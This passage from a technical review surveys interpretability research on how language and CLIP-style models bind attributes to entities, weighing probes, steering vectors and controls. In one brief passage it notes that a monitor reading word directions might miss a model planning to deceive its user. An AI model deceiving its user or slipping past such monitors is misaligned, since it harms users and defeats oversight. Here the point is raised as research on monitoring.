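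In each model, the researchers found a single direction in one layer that encodes whether the model follows the context or its memory. If u is a vector of length 1 pointing in that direction, the position of an activation h along it is the number u·h. To set that number to a new value c without changing anything else, one calculates

h′ = h + (c − u·h)u.

One value of c favours "London" and another favours "Paris". The same direction also worked in versions of the models without the extra training and on prompts without an instruction.

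The direction has the same setting for every question, so it cannot specify a particular city. It must influence a choice between answers that the model obtains in some other way. This is good evidence for a shared control, but it does not show whether separate components supply the two answers or one component supplies both, as in Li and colleagues' example.

### Copying is easier to induce than recall

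The two directions of control are not equally easy. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, studied three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of sentences containing the same false answer. One sentence links it to the subject, for instance by placing Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica, in the Americas. The other mentions the Americas in an unrelated sentence about gardening. They averaged the activations over thousands of such sentences and took the difference:

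v = average for unrelated sentences − average for linking sentences.

Adding a multiple of v to an activation should make the model treat the false answer as irrelevant, and subtracting one should make the model more likely to copy that answer.

Subtracting 3v was enough to induce copying. It worked at the false answer, the subject and the last token, and barely reduced the text's fluency. Restoring recall required adding 30v, which worked only at the false answer and made the text less fluent. Attention to the false answer then fell and attention to the subject rose, which suggests that the model recalled the fact once it stopped attending to the false answer.

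The multipliers exaggerate the contrast, because v is a different vector in each layer and the two interventions worked best in different layers. Copying was easier to induce, but on one set of questions it succeeded less often, peaking at 34% and 46% in the two larger models, while restored recall peaked at 66% and 74%. The prompts also told the models to copy the answer from the context if it was there, which may have made copying easier to trigger.

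The more important limitation for binding is that answers in this condition counted as copying even though the context did not link them to the subject of the question. The contexts were sentences such as "Official logs include the Dublin entry", so a model that answered "Dublin" was copying without any binding to support the answer. Exchanging binding vectors, by contrast, changed which attribute in the prompt the model assigned to each person.

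### Word lists in hybrid models

In recent hybrid models, researchers can remove much more than a few heads. These models combine attention, which keeps a separate record of every earlier token, with recurrent layers, which compress everything so far into a fixed-size state. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had such models read a text, deleted either the attention record or the recurrent state, and then asked a question. The models still used both components to process the question.

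One test comes from research on false memories in people. The model is given a list such as "bed, rest, pillow, dream, blanket" and asked whether the word "sleep" was in it. Intact models never answered yes for an absent word. The table shows how often they answered yes after one of the two components had lost its information about the list.

| Model | Recurrent state only: associated word, absent | Recurrent state only: unrelated word, absent | Recurrent state only: word in the list | Attention record only: associated word, absent |
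|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 87% | 10% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89% | 1% | 93% | 1% |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 45% | 0% | 72% | 5% |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 99% | 18% | 99% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 29% | 1% | 48% | 29% |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 72% | 0% | 100% | 32% |

In the first three models, the recurrent state seems to preserve the theme of the list but not a reliable record of its words. The false "yes" depends on both sources, because the prompt supplies "bed" and "pillow" and training supplies their association with "sleep". A model that had lost the list and answered "yes" to everything would have accepted the unrelated words too.

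The results for the other models are harder to interpret. With only the attention record, Falcon-H1-7B also answered yes for 56% of unrelated words, so it was generally unreliable. In Qwen3.5-27B, the rate for associated words was the same whichever component the researchers kept, though the results for the two largest models come from a single run.

A related test used lists containing words such as "sunflower" and "moonlight", then asked whether "sunlight" had appeared. With only the recurrent state, Qwen3.5-4B answered yes for 32% of such recombined words, compared with 18% and 5% when the list contained only one of the two parts. Afendulev and colleagues conclude that the state keeps the parts of words but loses the binding between them. But "sunlight" is also related in meaning to both listed words, so the higher rate might come from the list having two associated words instead of one.

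Their evidence about bindings between separate words is stronger. They wrote pairs of contexts that had the same dictionary keys but different values and different instructions about which language to answer in. They then combined the attention record from one context with the recurrent state from the other. In the four smaller models, the value matched the context that supplied the attention record in practically every trial, while the language matched the context that supplied the recurrent state in 87–100% of trials. With the recurrent state alone, these models never retrieved a correct value.

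Since the keys and values were arbitrary, the models could not have learned the pairs in training. Both records also came from processing a text normally, so the result is less likely to be a side effect of deleting part of the model's state. But the attention record and the recurrent state both hold information about the prompt, so the experiment separates two ways of carrying the prompt forward and doesn't show where the weights store the association between "bed" and "sleep".

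### Interventions on crossed pairs

Yu and colleagues, Ortu and colleagues, and Jin and colleagues identified their heads using prompts that contain one entity and one false attribute. In such prompts, suppressing a copied word looks the same as suppressing a binding. For example, if strengthening a head makes a model less likely to answer "Italy" when asked which country Paris is in, the head could be suppressing either the word "Italy" or the binding between Paris and Italy. Crossed pairs would separate the two.

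| What the head does | "Paris is in Italy." | "Paris is in Italy. Rome is in France." |
|---|---|---|
| Suppresses any country in the prompt | Italy falls | Italy and France both fall |
| Suppresses the country that the prompt links to Paris | Italy falls | Italy falls |
| Promotes the memorised country | France rises | France rises |

With the single statement, all three heads move the answer from "Italy" towards "France". Ortu and colleagues looked at the two scores separately, which distinguishes a head that promotes "France" from one that suppresses "Italy". But only the crossed prompt can show whether the suppression depends on the link to Paris. Campregher and colleagues' results suggest that the heads they studied would lower the scores of both countries. Weakening or strengthening such a head changes how much the model copies but does not test whether the model has bound Italy to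 Paris.

Another check would be to use the crossed prompt to ask about Rome as well. A head that depends on the binding should then suppress "France" but not "Italy", even though the two statements in the prompt have not changed.

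## What probes read when they seem to detect binding

A probe that reads from a model's activations that Alice lives in Laos can be right for any of the reasons that a model's answer can be right. It may also be right because it learned from its own training examples which words go together. That knowledge would be in the probe, not the language model's weights, so it isn't a stored association, and detecting it requires different controls.

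### Beakers that keep their contents

An influential probing study seemed to show that language models track a changing situation. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) trained probes on two older models, BART and T5. One of their datasets, Alchemy, describes seven beakers of coloured liquid and then gives instructions to pour, mix or drain. After each instruction, the probe classified statements such as "the first beaker has 1 red". A beaker counted as correct only if the probe classified every statement about it correctly. The probe got 75.0% of beakers right for BART and 75.5% for T5, but it got all seven right at once in only 7.6% of cases for BART and 14.3% for T5.

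The probe read the average activation over the words that first described the beaker, such as "The first beaker has 2 green". The encoders in BART and T5 process text in both directions, so these activations could contain information from later instructions. But they also contain information about the original description. Because the researchers had already selected the words describing that beaker, the probe could report its original contents even if the model had linked nothing to it.

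In *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, Kim and Schuster (2023) found that shortcuts explain nearly all of the probe's score. An instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers, so 62.7% of the states the probe had to identify were the same as at the start. In another 24.9%, a beaker that had held liquid was now empty. An instruction such as "Drain the fourth beaker" is enough to determine this, whatever the beaker held before. Only the remaining 12.4% required combining the description with the instructions. The probe scored 86.8% on the two easier kinds together and 3.1% on the remaining cases, which contributed about 0.4 percentage points to its total.

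Li and colleagues reported that always giving the original contents scores 62.7%, and that a network with random weights reached 64.9%. Such a network has learned no associations, but its activations still differ from word to word, which is presumably how the probe could read the original description.

The second dataset came from a text-based game, where the probes scored 95.2% and 96.9%. Some statements, such as that the chest drawer is in the bedroom, were true in every game. Kim and Schuster found that always giving the most common answer from the training games scored 88.5%. The probes could have learned these regularities themselves. The language models had also received extra training on the games and may have memorised the same facts, but the experiment doesn't show that they did.

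Li and colleagues also took the activations for one beaker's description from a run in which an instruction emptied that beaker, and copied them into a run with a different instruction. The model's next instruction was then more often consistent with the effects of both instructions. Kim and Schuster object that the copied activations always came from a run with a "drain" instruction, so they may have carried a trace of that word rather than a full record of the beaker. Repeating the test with pouring or mixing would help distinguish between these explanations.

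This reanalysis demonstrates three shortcuts: copying the first description, reacting to a single word, and learning regularities of the dataset. It gives no evidence that the models relied on associations from their original training. It also doesn't show that language models can't track entities, a question that Kim and Schuster left open. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) have since compared the probabilities that models assign to right and wrong locations at the end of short stories. A Pythia model with 410 million parameters did about as well as people. Results were similar when made-up words or improbable objects replaced the usual ones, which is evidence against stored associations as the explanation.

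Newer probes can still copy the first description instead of reading the current state. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) used a task in which instructions move objects between boxes. Their probes identified the original contents with 54–87% accuracy and the current contents with 0–29%. They also probed four code models for the final value of a variable in a Python program. In three of the four, the probe was 2.8 to 3.7 times as accurate as guessing among all the values in the data. But the probes were only 0.9 to 1.2 times as accurate as guessing among the values in the prompt, so they may have read only which values were present.

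### A separate measure for the link

The propositional probes of Feng and colleagues avoid some of these problems by treating words and links separately. A probe for each kind of word (names, countries, foods and jobs) detects which ones the text mentions and where. The method then links these words using a measure called binding similarity. If the probes find Alice, Bob, Laos and Peru, the method compares the activation at "Laos" with those at "Alice" and "Bob" and assigns Laos to the more similar name.

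The similarity should depend on the binding vectors, the tags that mark which name and country belong together, and not on the words. To find the right directions, Feng and colleagues took contexts with two people and moved both people's tags to the midpoint between them. They did the same for the countries, so that the model could only guess. They then considered small changes x to the name's activation and y to the country's. If F(x, y) is the probability that the model now gives to the correct country, the useful quantity is

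H = ∂²F / ∂x∂y.

This second derivative is large where a change to the name helps only in combination with a particular change to the country, as one would expect of matching tags. The researchers kept the 50 most important of the 5,120 directions in Tulu-2-13B, a model built on Llama 2. The similarity of two activations s and t is

d(s, t) = Σ wᵢ² (uᵢ·s)(uᵢ·t),

where each u is one of the 50 directions and w is its weight.

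The method recovered all six links in 97% of simple texts about two people, each with a country, a food and a job. It did so for 55% of the texts when the same facts were rewritten as short stories, and for 26% when the stories were translated into Spanish. In many of these failures, the method missed only some of the links. The average overlap between its list and the true one (the number of links on both lists divided by the number on either) was 0.90 for the stories and 0.78 for the translations.

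With 50 random directions in place of the chosen ones, the method never recovered all six links, and the overlap was 0.33 on the simple texts. Guessing would give the same overlap, because if three of six links are right, the two lists share three of nine distinct links. The word probes alone therefore identify the words but not the links between them, so word presence can't explain the 97%.

The similarity the probe measures partly follows the order in which names and attributes appear, and in texts about three people it doesn't clearly distinguish the second from the third. Feng and colleagues point out that the model's answers also become unreliable when the order is unusual, so the probe may be picking up order because the model uses it.

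These texts pair people with arbitrary attributes, so stored associations can't help, but they can affect the results of the gender test. Feng and colleagues wrote 400 contexts about people's jobs and genders, some agreeing with stereotypes and some opposing them. One context puts a nurse in Singapore and a CEO in Canada, then identifies Singapore's resident as male and Canada's as female. "CEO" and "female" are linked through Canada and never appear in the same sentence. The researchers compared the model's completion of "The gender of the CEO is" with the probe's answer, "male" or "female", depending on which it measures as more similar to "CEO". Both were more accurate when the context agreed with the stereotype, but the difference was much smaller for the probe.

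Every context contains both genders, and the researchers varied the sentence order, so neither the presence of a gender word nor sentence order can explain why stereotypical contexts were easier. A stored association affects what a binding probe reads here, as it did in Klein and colleagues' Dutch study.

It is less clear how the association gets in. Feng and colleagues conclude that gender bias affects the model twice, when it binds the gender to the job and again when it answers, and that the probe escapes only the second effect. But the association could also enter through the similarity measure. Each activation is the sum of a word part and a tag, so the similarity has four terms:

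d(CEO, male) = d(word, word) + d(word, tag) + d(tag, word) + d(tag, tag).

The method assumes that only the last term matters. If some of the 50 directions carry information about gender, the first term could be higher for "CEO" and "male" than for "CEO" and "female" even when the model has bound everything correctly. Feng and colleagues suspect that some of their directions have nothing to do with binding. One could check this by measuring the similarity in texts that mention a CEO and both genders without giving the CEO's gender. Until someone does, it is possible but not established that the stored association distorts the binding itself.

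Dai and colleagues applied their cell-based method to the same kind of prompt. The method reads the activation at "female" and predicts the number of the person that attribute belongs to, without using the activation at "CEO". It was 95% accurate on stereotypical prompts and 94% on anti-stereotypical ones, so the stereotype made almost no difference. By the formula used earlier, the binding determined 95 + 94 − 100 = 89% of the readings.

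This result fits the idea that the bias in the propositional probe came from its similarity measure. However, Dai and colleagues used newer models, Llama 3-8B and Qwen3-8B, which may bind more reliably than Tulu-2-13B. Running both methods on one model would show which explanation is right.

### Who treated whom

A sentence can also bind a person to a role. In "The doctor treated the nurse", the doctor is the agent, who acts, and the nurse is the grammatical patient, the one acted on. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, trained probes to read these roles in three models with 12 to 27 billion parameters. Their 2,400 sentences used three word pairs: doctor and nurse, teacher and student, and driver and passenger. The person whose role the probe had to read was the agent in half of the sentences and the patient in the other half, and came first equally often in each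 role. A probe that recognised only the word or its position would therefore score 50%.

The study mainly examined a small part of the residual stream that other researchers had proposed for monitoring models. Each word in the vocabulary has a direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that word later. The most active of these directions form a readable list of words the model may be about to produce, which is why the paper calls this part of the stream "verbalizable". The table shows how well probes did with the 16 most active word directions, 16 random directions, and the full stream, with ranges across the three models.

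| What the probe reads | Last token, familiar word pair | Last token, new word pair | The person's own token, new word pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full residual stream | 97.5–98.9% | 28.3% | 59.4–64.4% |
| Stream without the word directions | 94.9–98.4% | 28.1% | 60.3–62.6% |
| Word directions only | 57.3–58.7% | 32.0% | 51.0–52.4% |
| Random directions | 58.9–64.3% | not reported | 57.5–71.3% |

The first column shows that the activation at the end of the sentence depends on who acted. A stored association, such as a tendency for doctors to treat people, can't produce this accuracy, because the design balances the roles. But the probe could have learned a separate rule for each pair, such as one for the doctor and the nurse and another for the teacher and the student. A probe that had learned a general code for agents would also work on a pair it had not seen. This probe scored 28.3% on that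 test.

The information may still be present despite a score so far below 50%, since reversing every answer would give 71.7%. Dawlah and colleagues attribute the reversal to their probing setup because the reversal affected every part of the stream alike. They therefore treat the familiar pairs as their main test.

Their argument shows that the reversal isn't peculiar to the word directions, but it doesn't explain the cause. With only two pairs to learn from, the probe might rely on some feature that accompanies the agent in both of them but the patient in the third. Whatever the cause, the probe's rules at this position work only for the word pairs it was trained on, so the 98.9% is not evidence of a general code for roles.

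The scores at the person's own token are more encouraging than they look. "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The doctor was treated by the lawyer" both begin with "The doctor", and these models process text only from left to right, so the activation at "doctor" can't reveal the doctor's role. It can reveal the role only when the doctor is mentioned second. If the other sentence types work the same way, the best possible score is about 75%.

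Even so, 59.4–64.4% isn't strong evidence of binding. In "The lawyer was treated by the doctor", the word "by" marks the doctor's role, and a probe could use this cue with any pair of people. Probes on the random directions also did about as well as those on the full stream, and in Qwen3.6-27B they did 12 points better. The full-stream probe, with its thousands of dimensions, had probably fitted peculiarities of its two training pairs.

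A stored association may contribute to the models' answers, though. For one set of sentences, the paper reports the log odds of "doctor" over "lawyer" when the model had to say who treated someone.

| Sentence | Log odds of "doctor" over "lawyer" |
|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | +8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | +8.37 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | −1.00 |
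| The lawyer treated the doctor. | −2.38 |

The more probable answer is right each time, but the average is +3.44, so the odds favour the doctor by about 31 to 1 before the roles have any effect. Dawlah and colleagues suggest that the model is more confident about naming the agent than about declining to name the patient. But with two candidates, declining to name the doctor means naming the lawyer, who is the agent in those sentences. A likelier explanation is that training linked "doctor" with "treated". This is a single example, and the same sentences with "greeted" would be a useful control.

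The word directions carried little information about roles. In the last-token test with familiar pairs, they carried slightly less than random directions did. More flexible probes didn't change this. Dawlah and colleagues conclude that a monitor based on word directions might not distinguish a model that plans to deceive its user from a user who plans to deceive the model, because both cases involve the same words.

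The model may still need these directions even though a probe finds little in them. When Dawlah and colleagues removed the ten most active ones at the person's token in Gemma-3-27B-IT, the model's accuracy about roles fell from 99.0% to 74.0%. It still identified which person matched a professional description 92% of the time, and removing random directions barely hurt performance. The other two models showed no clear effect. The researchers also pushed activations along directions associated with roles, and this affected binding no more than pushing along directions for people who weren't in the sentence. This evidence is weak because a separate check on their editing method failed in all three models.

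### Matching the control to the shortcut

No single control covers all of these shortcuts.

| Control | Shortcut that it detects | Result if the probe uses the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels for words | The probe's memory of words | It learns the random labels nearly as well as the real ones |
| Held-out words | The probe's memory of words or word pairs | It fails on new words |
| Fresh random pairs in every prompt | Stored association, or the probe's memory of pairs | It does no better than guessing |
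| Anti-stereotypical pairs | Stored association | It does worse than on stereotypical pairs |
| Query swap | Word presence or recency | Its reading stays the same when the question changes |

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the use of random labels. They gave every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label, kept it the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the probe to predict it. Since the labels mean nothing, the probe has to memorise them. The selectivity of a probe is

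selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the random labels.

A linear probe for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, scored 97.2% with the real labels and 71.2% with the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network, which is a more flexible probe, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. It gained only 0.1 points on the real labels but was much better at memorising the random ones.

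However, high accuracy on random labels doesn't always come from the probe itself. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that uses prompts instead of a separate classifier. It reached 74.48% on random labels, about 20 points below its score on the real ones. By this measure it was the least selective method in the paper, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The activations contain the identity of each word, and a method that reads it easily will learn any labelling of words. This violates the control's assumption that the activations contain nothing that helps with the random labels.

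The same problem would arise in the study of roles. Its three word pairs allow only six combinations of pair and agent, so a probe could probably learn random labels for them as easily as the real ones. Success on this control would mean that the probe may have learned a separate rule for each pair. It would not mean that the activations lack the roles, because the probe could learn the random labels only if the activations encoded who had acted.

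Shuffling the labels also has to preserve their relationship to any suspected shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), that shortcut was position, because activations from earlier steps in a model's written reasoning had the desired effect more often than those from later steps. The researchers shuffled the real labels only among activations from the same step. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, so they were reading more than position. A comparable control for binding would shuffle the attributes only among prompts in which the relevant pair has the same place in the list.

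In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) combined fresh random pairs with a query swap. Each prompt pairs eight nouns with eight actions, adds filler, and ends with a question about which action belongs to one noun. The probe reads the activation at the end of the question. For the swap, the researchers kept the pairs and their order fixed and asked about each noun in turn. A probe that detects only which actions are present, or which came last, gives the same reading all eight times and is right once, so it scores 12.5%.

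The probe beat the baseline in 15 of 16 models, and by an average of 37.1 percentage points across all 16. The exception was Pythia-410M, at 10.9%. When the test was repeated with four pairs on four models, the probe read the action of the noun in the new question 73–87% of the time. It read the action of the noun in the original question 10–13% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing.

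The query swap is the most convincing of these controls because only the entity in the question changes. It doesn't rule out pairing by position, since each action is right next to its noun. It also doesn't show that the link existed before the question. By the end of the question, an accurate model may already have retrieved its answer, and the probe may be reading that answer. In Qwen2.5-14B, for instance, the probe scored 97.8% and the model 97.9%.

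### Correct bindings behind wrong answers

Trials that the model gets wrong avoid this last problem, because a probe that copied the model's answer would be wrong too. In the 14 models with enough errors to analyse, Ravulapalli and colleagues found that the probe read the correct action on an average of 32% of these trials, compared with a baseline of 12.5%. The highest rate was 65%, in OPT-1.3B. The pairs were new in every prompt, so the information can't have come from the weights.

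It is tempting to conclude that the model knew the binding and lost it on the way to the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a simple counterexample. Suppose that the right answer is A half of the time and B the other half, and that the model's final activation records which one it is. The model then computes these scores:

| Right answer | Score of A | Score of B | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
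| A | 0 | −2 | A |
| B | 0 | −1 | A |

The model always outputs A, so it is wrong whenever B is right. On every one of those errors, a probe of the activation correctly reads B. The output scores contain the same information, since B scores −1 when it is right and −2 when it is wrong, but even the higher score is below A's. A strong prior in favour of A could produce this pattern.

Testing whether information disappears requires comparing a probe of the final activation with a similar classifier that sees only the scores. Ravulapalli and Chadha did this on 193 errors of the fully trained Pythia-1.4B and found no detectable advantage for the activation. However, the test was weak because neither classifier had clearly learned to read the binding. On prompts with new wording, they were right on only 14.0% and 18.1% of the errors, while guessing among the six actions in the prompt would be right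 on 16.7%.

Other results suggest that the models' own scores contain at least part of the information. Ravulapalli and colleagues tested six models that had to follow a variable through a Python program. A probe recovered the right value on many errors, but it never did better than the models' scores. In 29–41% of cases, the right value was the model's second choice. Disagreement between the probe and the model predicted errors better than the model's confidence in its answer did, but not measurably better than the spread of the model's probabilities, which requires no probe.

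The binding that a probe reads can be used to correct the model. Whenever the probe and the model disagreed, Ravulapalli and colleagues changed the activation h at the end of the question to

h′ = h + 0.5 × |h| × v,

where v is a vector of length 1. It points from the average activation for the action that the model gave towards the average for the action that the probe read. This uses no knowledge of the right answer. With six pairs per prompt, accuracy rose in all eight models, by an average of 16.8 percentage points. Pythia-1.4B improved from 32% to 75%, while Qwen2.5-14B, which was already at 89%, gained less than a point. Random pushes of the same size corrected only 2–18% of errors. The method also spoiled some correct answers, between 3% and 36% of them depending on the model.

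These repairs show that the probe's reading was often right and that the activation at this point influences the answer. They don't show that the model normally uses the same direction, or that the repair corrects a binding. The push moves the activation towards its typical value for a particular answer, so it may just insert the probe's answer. The same push works when the researchers supply the right answer without a probe.

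Ravulapalli and Chadha applied the repair to Pythia-1.4B at three stages of training. The table shows how many errors each kind of push corrected.

| Training step | Errors | Push towards the right answer | Push towards the probe's reading | Random push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |

By step 8,000, pushing the model towards the right answer already corrected 80% of errors. Pushing it towards the probe's reading corrected only 19%, and made so many correct answers wrong that overall accuracy fell slightly. The later improvement therefore probably came mainly from the probe's readings becoming more accurate, although the saved results don't include the trial-by-trial data needed to confirm this.

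When the experiment was repeated with the intervention always at the same place, the method corrected at most 19% of errors in four small models outside the Pythia family. Even a push towards the right answer corrected no more than 38%. When a later instruction in the prompt replaced the original binding, the probe's accuracy on errors was close to the baseline, so it was of little use for correcting them. A better test of whether a faulty binding caused an error would be to correct the tag at the noun, without pushing the model towards any particular action, and see whether the right answer follows.

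## Typical colours against shown colours in image-and-text models

A picture of a blue strawberry separates information in the context from associations stored in the weights more cleanly than a false sentence does, because a picture contains no claim for the model to correct. The picture takes the place of the prompt, and only it can provide the right answer to "What colour is the strawberry here?" Training has linked strawberries to red, so the answer "red" suggests a stored association.

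Researchers can also make sure that the shown colour conflicts with the stored one. *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) describes a set of pictures of recoloured objects, whose new colours come from the five that an image-and-text model rated least likely for each object. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses 469 of these pictures and asks what colour each object is in the picture and what colour it usually is. It analyses only the objects for which the model answers both questions correctly, so the model must have stored their usual colours.

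A picture of one object has the same weakness as a prompt with one candidate answer, so testing binding takes at least two objects.

### The purple lemon

Much of the research with two objects concerns CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has two encoders. One turns a picture into a single vector and the other does the same for a caption. Training on pictures and captions from the web pushed matching pairs towards similar vectors. The match between a picture and a caption is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

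score = (image vector · caption vector) / (length of image vector × length of caption vector).

CLIP scores how well captions match a picture, so experimenters take the highest-scoring caption as its answer. In *When are Lemons Purple?*, Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022) made 494 pictures of two different fruits or vegetables side by side and compared captions such as "In this picture, the color of the lemon is purple" for five colours. With a single object in the picture, CLIP chose the right colour 92.9% of the time. With two, it chose the right colour 1.1% of the time and the other object's colour 93.2% of the time, such as purple for a lemon next to an aubergine.

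The researchers call this the concept association bias. It is surprising because the colours in the pictures match those in the training data. The lemon, for example, is yellow in both. A model that answered from stored associations alone would have scored 100%.

Their explanation is that CLIP treats both picture and caption as a "bag of concepts", an unordered collection. The picture contains a lemon, an aubergine, yellow and purple. Because training tied "lemon" to yellow, the word "lemon" already accounts for the yellow in the picture, and adding "yellow" to the caption barely improves the match. Adding "purple" accounts for the purple and, through the stored association between purple and aubergines, for part of the aubergine. So "purple lemon" matches more of the picture than "yellow lemon".

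The table shows which colour three kinds of model would give for the lemon.

| Picture | Binding | Memory of lemons | Bag of concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow lemon, purple aubergine | Yellow (right) | Yellow (right) | Purple (wrong) |
| Purple lemon, yellow aubergine | Purple (right) | Yellow (wrong) | Purple (right) |
| Red lemon, green aubergine | Red (right) | Yellow (wrong) | Red or green, 50% each |

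One might expect a model without bindings to choose the right one of two colours in a picture half the time, since it has no basis for preferring either. When the objects have their natural colours, stored associations push the model towards the wrong colour in nearly every picture, so a lack of binding looks like a systematic error. When Yamada and colleagues used objects in unusual colours, CLIP chose the right colour 43.6% of the time and the other object's colour 51.7% of the time. CLIP probably binds no better in these pictures than in the natural ones, but the associations no longer push it towards the wrong answer.

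The bias also occurs with parts of objects, such as a camera's lens, and in ordinary photographs. Yamada and colleagues inspected 100 of CLIP's errors on colour questions from a standard test and attributed about half of them to this bias.

### When a lower bias is not better binding

To compare models, Yamada and colleagues turn the two percentages into one score:

bias = (share naming the other object's colour − share correct + 1) / 2.

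CLIP scored (0.932 − 0.011 + 1) / 2, or 0.96, on this measure. Models trained partly to write captions scored lower, and OFA, which learned only by predicting text, scored 0.11. OFA named the right colour in 85.5% of the two-object pictures, but the objects had their natural colours, so it could have answered from memory alone. The result therefore doesn't show that OFA bound the colours to the objects.

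Extra training on CLIP shows that the bias can fall without the model reliably naming the right colour. Yamada and colleagues added a transformer layer that combines the picture and the text, and trained it to answer questions about photographs. With CLIP's own weights frozen, the bias fell from 0.96 to 0.37. On unusual colours, however, this version was right only 21.6% of the time. It named the other object's colour 7.7% of the time and a colour that neither object had in the remaining 71% of cases. Yamada and colleagues suggest that the training mainly taught the model which colours usually go with which objects. One variant, with a different text encoder and pre-training on 9.18 million image–text pairs, gave better evidence of binding. On the same pictures, it was right 57.4% of the time and named the other object's colour only 10.5% of the time.

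In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (July 2026), Fathi, Ayar and colleagues tested a different way of matching pictures to captions. They turned Stable Diffusion 2, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step, into a classifier. They added noise to a picture, had the model predict that noise once for each candidate caption, and chose the caption with the smallest prediction error. The baseline was OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP that uses the same text encoder as Stable Diffusion 2.

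| Colours | Model | One object: correct | Two objects: correct | Two objects: other object's colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | OpenCLIP | 0.958 | 0.112 | 0.867 |
| Natural | Diffusion classifier | 0.776 | 0.212 | 0.640 |
| Unnatural | OpenCLIP | 1.000 | 0.619 | 0.361 |
| Unnatural | Diffusion classifier | 1.000 | 0.615 | 0.339 |

On natural colours, the diffusion classifier was correct about twice as often as the baseline, but it was still wrong most of the time. On unnatural colours, the two models performed almost equally well, and both favoured the correct colour.

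The old bias may explain part of that last result, which looks like binding. Fathi and colleagues describe the carrot and aubergine in one of their example pictures as having swapped colours. Swapping leaves the bag of concepts unchanged, so a model without bindings would again prefer "purple carrot", which is now correct. The more pictures of this kind the set contains, the weaker the 62% is as evidence of binding. Using colours that neither object normally has would avoid the problem.

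Fathi and colleagues also had the diffusion model redraw pictures to match a caption. When the picture showed a table and a round clock, and the caption mentioned "a square table and another object", squared shapes appeared on the clock. This is fairly direct evidence that the model had applied "square" to the wrong object.

They extended the test to parts, materials, shapes, sizes and temperatures, and report that with two objects the diffusion classifier was less biased and more accurate than OpenCLIP in every category. But it was less accurate on materials, where it was right 7.9% of the time and OpenCLIP 25.9%. Its bias score for materials was lower only because it rarely named either object's material.

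### Whether CLIP has the bindings

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, argue that a caption about one object is an unfair test, because CLIP's training rewards the caption that best covers the whole picture, and "purple lemon" covers more of it. So they used captions that describe every object, such as "yellow sphere and red cube", and compared each with a version that had the colours swapped. CLIP still did little better than chance, choosing the right caption 50–58% of the time on three sets of computer-generated scenes.

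For each kind of object, they then trained one linear probe to read its colour or texture from the image vector alone and another from the caption vector alone. On new scenes, the image probes were right 95–99% of the time and the caption probes 99–100%. The researchers conclude that CLIP encodes the bindings but fails to align them between images and text.

To test this, they left CLIP's weights alone and multiplied each caption vector by a matrix A before comparing it with the image vector:

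new score = image vector · (A × caption vector).

Training A to tell correct captions from swapped ones raised accuracy to 94–97% on new scenes. The gain was smaller on photographs. In one test of attributes, accuracy rose from 63% to 69%.

The paper compares these probes with guessing among all the attributes in a dataset, which is right 12–25% of the time. The present-set baseline is stricter, at 50% when the two objects differ in colour. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained networks with CLIP's architecture solely to report which colours were present. Probes on these networks scored 66% for pictures and 85% for captions. CLIP's vectors clearly contain more information about which colour belongs to which object, but a network can preserve much of this pairing in a caption without being trained to do so.

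In a follow-up, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, the same group explains why the probes succeed. A bag of concepts would add up a vector for each colour and shape:

u(red) + u(cube) + u(blue) + u(sphere).

This sum stays the same if the colours trade places. CLIP's vectors are closer to a sum over whole objects:

u(red cube) + u(blue sphere),

which changes. For one set of pictures, sums over objects accounted for up to 84% of the variation in the image vectors, and sums over concepts for up to 71%. When the researchers subtracted the two object vectors, a probe's accuracy at identifying the objects fell from 96% to 1%. Subtracting only the colour and shape vectors left it at 85%.

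Even this result is only partly due to training, because probes on networks with random weights identified both objects in 71% of pictures and 60% of captions.

The object vectors also seem to follow no simple rule, so the vector for "red cube" is apparently hard to work out from other red things and other cubes. Uselis and colleagues trained a small network to predict CLIP's vector for a scene from a list of its colours and shapes, then tested it on objects missing from its training. Given enough training objects, the predicted vectors had the right colours and shapes more than 80% of the time. For image encoders, they never had the right objects more than 20% of the time.

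This is consistent with the success of the earlier probes. Their test scenes were new, but a probe for the colour of cubes can recognise a red cube only if its training data included one. If each encoder has its own irregular code for every combination, the codes are unlikely to match, which would explain why CLIP fails when it compares a picture with a caption.

*Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that in a shared space with certain geometric properties, swapped pairings must have identical vectors. Probes can tell CLIP's vectors for such pairings apart, so CLIP must lack at least one of those properties. Uselis and colleagues trained small models from scratch that did handle new combinations. A formula that multiplies the codes for colours and shapes described these models' vectors better than one that only adds them.

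### Information beyond colours and shapes

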